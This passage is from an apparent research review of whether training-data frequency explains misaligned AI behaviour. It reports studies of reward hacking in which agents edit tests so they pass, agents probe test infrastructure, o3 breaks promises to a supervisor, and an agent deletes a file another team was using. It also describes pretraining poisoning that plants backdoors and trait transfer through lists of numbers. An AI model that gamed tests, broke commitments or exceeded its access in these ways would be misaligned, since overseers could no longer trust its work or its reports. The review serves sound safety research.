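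Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems. They had made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with a prompt approving of cheating scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

They then tried to get the same benefit from documents. Before the reward-based training, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model began to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

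Someone who counted favourable descriptions of reward hacking would have predicted the opposite. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between reward hacking and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. The documents alone raised misalignment on one test, so part of the difference existed before the reward-based training. The main result still held without that test.

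The benefit of the approving prompt is less certain. Jose and Stastny report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable improvement from it in another replication.

### Villains on the web

One explanation for the spread is that models learn to represent different kinds of character in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples makes a harmful one more active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal "toxic persona" feature that became more active when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect.

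In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web text that gives rise to persona features. They first found features that could cause misalignment in four open models when artificially strengthened. Strengthening a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features. The top documents were often about villains, domination and harmful power.

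Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing must therefore have mattered as well as the subject matter. Villain stories could still have an effect in pretraining, where a model is trained on far more of them. The researchers also had to substitute an open corpus for the models' training data, which was undisclosed.

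### Scoring examples by a trait

Influence functions can rank fine-tuning examples, but the usual score is based on a single answer and can reflect its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech law. The standard method linked this answer to training examples about topics such as tax relief and food.

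Their alternative starts from a trait. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal representations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Kowal and colleagues replaced the gradient of the answer's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of

**v** · **a**

where **a** is the model's internal representation at one layer and **v** is the trait's direction. The product is large when the representation points strongly towards the trait. A training example then scores highly if learning from it would make the trait more active, whatever words the answer happens to contain. For the revenge answer, this method found examples about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

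To test the method, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each were good and half were bad. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, retrained the models and had another model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

The trait-based scores separated harmful from harmless examples better than standard influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about ten times as high after training on a selected subset. The proportion of bad examples would not predict this increase, since half of the original examples were already bad.

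A faster method skips the gradients and measures only how strongly each example activates the trait's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full trait-based method and 1,161 for standard influence functions. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil.

The low-compute method also did best on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of them that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 but an evil score of 0.8.

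All these tests favour a method that starts from the right trait, because the researchers knew which trait they would measure. A developer who did not expect a particular kind of misbehaviour would have no direction to search for.

### Whether a few examples carry the effect

If a few examples caused most of the misalignment, removing them should prevent it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this with three datasets of bad advice, one each about cars, careers and education, with 6,000 examples per dataset. They trained most of their models on 5,900 examples from one dataset and kept 100 for testing. For each way of filtering the data, they trained OLMo 3 7B twelve times and asked the models 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice.

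| Bad career advice used for training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| All except a random 20% | about 45% |
| All except the 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| All except the 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |

Removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered misalignment by only five percentage points, so no small group was necessary for the effect. However, training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, was enough to cause slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. A carefully chosen 5% caused up to 60% misalignment, while another 5% caused only 20%.

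The number of bad examples matters up to a point. In one case, training on 1% of the data had little effect. Beyond a few hundred examples, which ones the model sees matters more than how many, and training on twenty times as much bad advice did not make the model worse.

It is also hard to tell from the text which examples will cause the most misalignment. More influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing examples by these properties changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence score. A separate program that rates harmfulness captured only part of the difference.

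The ranking also differed between models, so an example's influence depends on the model as well as the text. The rank correlation between most models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Scores from two training runs of the same model were usually much more similar, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using another model's scores, it was less effective than using OLMo's own.

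### Traits in lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which the training data have no visible connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any explicit reference to the animal and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained, and the student also came to prefer owls.

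The effect appeared when the teacher and student began as copies of the same model, but not when they had started training from different random parameters. The mathematics suggests why. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount **t**. Its outputs on number prompts then change by *J***t**, where *J* is a table of how much each output depends on each parameter. If a student with the same starting parameters learns to copy these outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is

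**s** = η *J*ᵀ*J***t**

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher, multiply the two changes:

**t** · **s** = η |*J***t**|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If **t** also made the teacher prefer owls, the student may acquire some of that preference. A student with different starting parameters may move away from the teacher, because the same parameter may have a different function in each model.

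Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning can occur when the teacher and student models have different starting points, but is much stronger when they share one. They compared each student's preference for an animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
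|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model designs | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for small models with 160 million parameters. Even in the last two rows, students exceeded every control far more often than expected by chance, but the effect was usually slight.

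Number frequencies can explain part of the transfer. Tang and colleagues recorded how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions, which removed any pattern in their order. In the small models, these random lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect. In four larger, billion-parameter models, they produced only 5 to 36%. Earlier studies of chat models had also found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

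The relevant count for the small models was therefore how often particular numbers appeared. A developer who searched the data for owls would find none and have no reason to connect an excess of certain numbers with an animal.

### Absolute count and share of the corpus

Even when researchers know which documents to count, they still have to decide whether the number of those documents or their share of the corpus matters. The two measures give different predictions when the corpus grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by adding the same number of deliberately harmful documents to the pretraining data of models of different sizes. The documents created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

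Developers often train larger models on more text, in this case about 20 tokens per parameter. If the added documents contain 420,000 tokens in total, their share of the training data therefore falls as the model grows.

| Model | Training text | Share taken up by the added documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% |

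The share of harmful documents is about 22 times smaller for the larger model, yet Souly and colleagues found the backdoor about equally strong there. A nearly constant number of documents was enough at every size they tested. Larger models can learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the dilution. To check this, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and again the number of harmful documents mattered more than their share.

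Text's share of the training data matters more when models memorise ordinary text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into two corpora, repeating some items up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token corpus. For the same number of repetitions, models with 8 billion parameters memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test.

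As with documents about misaligned AI, timing made a difference. Models with a billion parameters had forgotten the inserted text by the end of training if it appeared only in the first quarter. They memorised it better if it appeared only in the last quarter than if it was spread throughout.

The results may differ because a backdoor's trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so further training gives the model few competing examples, whereas a biography competes with many similar ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor somewhat.

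A third outcome is the general quality of a model's predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the pretraining text and found that the loss of quality followed an approximate power law, *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and stage of training. But they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so the number of corrupted tokens rose in proportion to the share, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

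### Clean data that strengthens an effect

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened a bad influence. Both counts assume that clean data can only weaken such an influence or leave it unchanged. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

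The number of lists from the German-speaking teacher stayed at 5,000, while their share of the data fell from 100% to less than 5%. Extra training time did not cause the change, because training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long produced no German. Even training on twenty times as many of these lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the student link German to the name Michael. In the original 5,000, the name and the number task always appear together, so German could go with either one. The student links German mainly to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves only the name to explain the difference. When the researchers removed the names from all the lists, the effect disappeared.

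They describe this with a simple statistical model. If the clean examples differ from the others only in lacking the name and the trait, the share of the trait that the student shows when the name appears is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *n*_c))

Here *n*_p is the number of examples from the German-speaking teacher and *n*_c is the number of clean ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the student resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration:

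- With 5,000 examples from the German-speaking teacher and no clean ones, *L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%.
- With 100,000 clean examples added, *L* = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%.

These results are close to the measured rates of 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match doesn't test the formula. The formula also fails in some cases. For example, a different model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 of the teacher's lists without any clean data.

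The effect can also occur with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt that asked for it. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers at most 6.7% of the time. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt. Only 194 examples of reward hacking remained, but the peak rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7%. With the ordinary prompt, it was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

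The clean data had to resemble the bad data to have much effect. With maths word problems as the clean data, the peak rate was 6.0%. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments covered only two small language models, and only in fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether clean text can strengthen a bad influence in the same way during pretraining.

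## How to test a frequency explanation of unsafe behaviour

Suppose a developer asks an agent, a model that works on its own with tools, to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The agent edits the test so that it passes and leaves the code broken. The model may have learned to do this from pretraining text, since public code includes changes in which programmers disable or weaken failing tests. It may also have learned it from reward-based training that gave full reward whenever the tests passed, even if the model had altered them.

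Counting bad examples led to wrong predictions in several experiments on emergent misalignment, so finding many such code changes would not be enough to confirm a frequency explanation. An investigator needs tests that the explanation could fail. The seven steps below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

### 1. Name the count and predict new cases

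A reasonable count is the share of code changes in the training data that make a failing test pass by editing only the test. Suppose this share is 10% in one programming language and 2% in another. If frequency explains the behaviour, the agent should alter tests more often in the first language. The investigator writes down the expected difference, creates new tasks in both languages and runs the agent on them. If the agent alters tests equally often in both languages, or more often in the second, this count does not explain the behaviour.

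The tasks must be equally hard in both languages. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models standard and harder versions of the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat. Every model cheated more on the harder versions. OpenAI's o3, for example, went from 11.8% to 19.6%.

An agent's context can also change how often it cheats, even when its training data stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Each run should therefore start with an empty record.

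Scoring is easier if the investigator knows in advance what a cheat will look like. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable cheats in coding tasks so that a program can record when a model uses one. Human or AI reviewers may miss some cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating, so its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

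Testing for differences in rare behaviour takes many runs. The investigator needs about 200 runs per language for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 1% and 2% with the same reliability takes about 2,300 runs per language.

### 2. Compare the base model with later versions

All versions of a model from one training run share the same pretraining text. If the base model rarely alters tests and the rate climbs during reward-based training, pretraining counts can't explain the climb. If the base model already alters tests as often as the released one, the rewards probably did not create the habit. The base model may first need a little training on honest examples of tool use so that it is able to open and edit files.

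Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared four versions of o3 from one run of reinforcement learning (reward-based training) that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on synthetic documents about what different authorities wanted. For the earliest and latest versions, one set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another set stated that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy from the documents.

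In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Pretraining counts alone can't explain why the late version sided so much more with the grader. A general increase in responsiveness to documents is also an unlikely explanation. In a related test of coding style, the late version sided with the grader more often than the early one, but its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

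These results do not show where the early version's behaviour came from. They come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and they measure broken promises and coding style rather than altered tests.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two other models that are closer to the case, the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Rewards can therefore produce this behaviour without any change to the pretraining text, though this doesn't establish whether they did so in a particular commercial agent.

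Pretraining may still determine whether a model produces a behaviour often enough for a reward to reinforce it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used deliberately flawed rewards, but in two settings the models did not learn to exploit them. The researchers hypothesise that the behaviour those rewards favoured was too rare in those settings.

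Whether training reinforces a rare behaviour can depend on how often the base model already does it. Suppose training includes 100,000 attempts. A model that alters tests once in 1,000 attempts will do so about 100 times, and each time the reward can strengthen the habit. A model that alters tests once in 10 million attempts has only about a 1% chance of doing so at all during training. The investigator should therefore measure the base model's rate, even if it is tiny.

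### 3. Compare models trained on similar text

Models from different companies cheat at very different rates, whereas we would expect similar rates if shared public text determined how often agents cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

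The table compares these rates with those of two DeepSeek models that Thaman tested on different tasks.

| Models compared | Cheating rates | What the gap rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8% and 62.8% | Public text common to both models as the cause of the gap | Differences in private or filtered text, example answers and rewards |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0% and 62.8% | A fixed rate for all of Google's models | Whether Google changed the text, the rewards or something else |
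| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.6% and 13.9% | Pretraining text as the cause of the gap, since both share it | Which part of post-training raised or lowered the rate |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than altering tests, so its figures can't be read as rates of altering tests. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Small differences between scores are also unreliable. For example, according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

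Comparing successive models from one company seldom isolates a cause, because developers change several things at once. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits changes ranging from the pretraining data mix to the grading in reinforcement learning. Nobody can tell from the two models' scores which change helped.

The DeepSeek pair is more informative. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, but trained R1-Zero directly from the base model with rewards. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' entire post-training differs. Thaman also did not test the base model, so rewards may have raised the cheating rate from nearly zero to 13.9%, or the base model may already have cheated that often and V3's example answers may have suppressed it.

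### 4. Search the corpus

If the corpus is open, the investigator can count the suspected text directly. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large corpora, does this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. Take a corpus of six words, "the test failed the test passed". Starting at each word in turn, reading to the end and sorting the results alphabetically gives:

1. failed the test passed
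2. passed
3. test failed the test passed
4. test passed
5. the test failed the test passed
6. the test passed

All occurrences of a phrase are now in neighbouring rows. "The test" begins rows 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. To find those rows, the program checks the middle row, discards the half of the list that can't contain the phrase and repeats. With 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes only about 42 rounds.

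*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace a model's answer back to its training text. It finds the longest word-for-word match starting at each point in the answer, keeps the matches that are long or contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2 32B in about 4.5 seconds. Those tokens include 1.6 billion from post-training, so an investigator can check which training stage the examples appear in.

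If examples of disabled tests are almost absent from the training data, or no more common in the languages where the agent cheats most, the frequency explanation is doubtful. But finding a match does not confirm it, because, as Liu and colleagues warn, a match does not show that the document influenced the answer. Lines that skip a test are common in code, so the agent's line would match some of them whether the model learned it from those files, from a manual or from its own rewarded attempts. The investigator should run the same search on honest fixes. If they match the corpus just as often, the matches are not evidence about cheating.

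Text that matches the training data may also be in the model's reasoning rather than its decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in its reasoning and about 1% in the decision. Some of this difference is because decisions are short, but matching text in an agent's reasoning is still poor evidence about why it chose to edit a test.

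A failed search is not conclusive either, because the tool requires exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Programmers often choose different names, so an investigator who searches only for exact matches will undercount how often similar code appears in the training data.

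### 5. Score documents against matched controls

Influence scores can find relevant text that shares no wording with the agent's output. They are unreliable for single documents, so the investigator should compare groups. One group would contain code changes that disable a failing test, and the control group would contain changes that repair the code, matched for programming language, length and vocabulary. For each document, the investigator subtracts its influence on an honest fix from its influence on the altered test.

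If the two groups score about the same, the result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because text that a model has learned well can get a low score. If the suspected group scores higher, the investigator has a better reason to retrain the model. Scores calculated only on the pretrained model don't reflect reward-based training, so they can't rule out that rewards contributed to the behaviour.

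### 6. Retrain with the suspected text removed

The most direct test is to train a small model on three versions of the corpus: the full text, the text without the suspected code changes, and the text without an equal amount of randomly chosen code. The model must be able to fix simple bugs. Each of the three resulting models then goes through reinforcement learning in two settings, one where it can earn the reward by altering the tests and one where it cannot alter them.

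| Cause of the altered tests | Full text, tests editable | Suspected text removed, tests editable | Full text, tests protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | High | Low | High |
| Rewards alone | High | High | Low |
| Text and rewards together | High | Low | Low |

The entries show how often to expect the model to alter tests when it later has the chance. If the rate stays high without the suspected text, or falls just as much when researchers remove random text instead, the frequency explanation fails. A partial fall is harder to interpret because the filter may have missed relevant code. In experiments on factual recall, models still learned many facts after researchers removed the text that most obviously stated them.

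If the unsafe behaviour requires both the text and the rewards, as in the last row, fixing either one would stop it, and neither is the sole cause.

A frequency explanation should also predict what happens at intermediate amounts. *Inoculation Prompting* used a design of this kind in fine-tuning, with datasets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the examples hacked the tests. Doing the same in pretraining takes a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 chip-hours for each model with 6.9 billion parameters, so training on three corpora with three repeats each would take about 180,000 chip-hours. Reward-based training and corpora with intermediate amounts would add to that total.

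### 7. Test the repair somewhere else

A repair can stop one form of cheating but leave others. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

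The investigator should therefore try the repaired agent on harder tasks, in other programming languages, and on tasks where it could cheat without changing the tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly reports that training on scenarios like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

Suppose that removing the suspected text from the training data stops the agent from altering tests, but the agent then cheats just as often in other ways. The text would explain which method the agent used but not why it cheated, so a frequency explanation of cheating in general would have failed.

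### What outsiders cannot do

For a closed model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, an outsider can predict new cases, compare published rates and test the released agent in new settings. The other steps require access to earlier versions of the model, its training corpus or its parameters. Højmark's team, which included Apollo Research researchers, could compare versions of o3 only because OpenAI took part in the study.

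Outsiders can carry out the full procedure on an open model. That would show what can make an agent alter tests, but not what made Gemini do it. Google could answer much of that second question by publishing how often the base model cheats and how the rate changes after each stage of training. It would not have to release any text or parameters.

### The cost of fixing the wrong thing

If rewards cause the behaviour, filtering the pretraining corpus is an expensive mistake, because the developer has to repeat pretraining. The agent may also become worse at legitimate work, since programmers sometimes have good reasons to disable a test. The next round of reward-based training could then bring the behaviour back. Adding text can fail too, as it did when Jose and Stastny tried to prevent misalignment with documents that presented reward hacking favourably.

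Changing the rewards when the training text caused the behaviour costs less, but the mistake is harder to notice. The agent may stop altering tests only where it expects the new grader to penalise it for doing so. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task. A developer who saw only the setting where the rate was 9% might think the problem was solved.

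Until the cause is known, the best first measure is to put the tests where the agent can't edit them. Thaman combined this kind of protection with stricter checks and less access to files. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks models completed hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). These measures mainly remove opportunities to cheat, so the agent may still cheat wherever the tests are unprotected.
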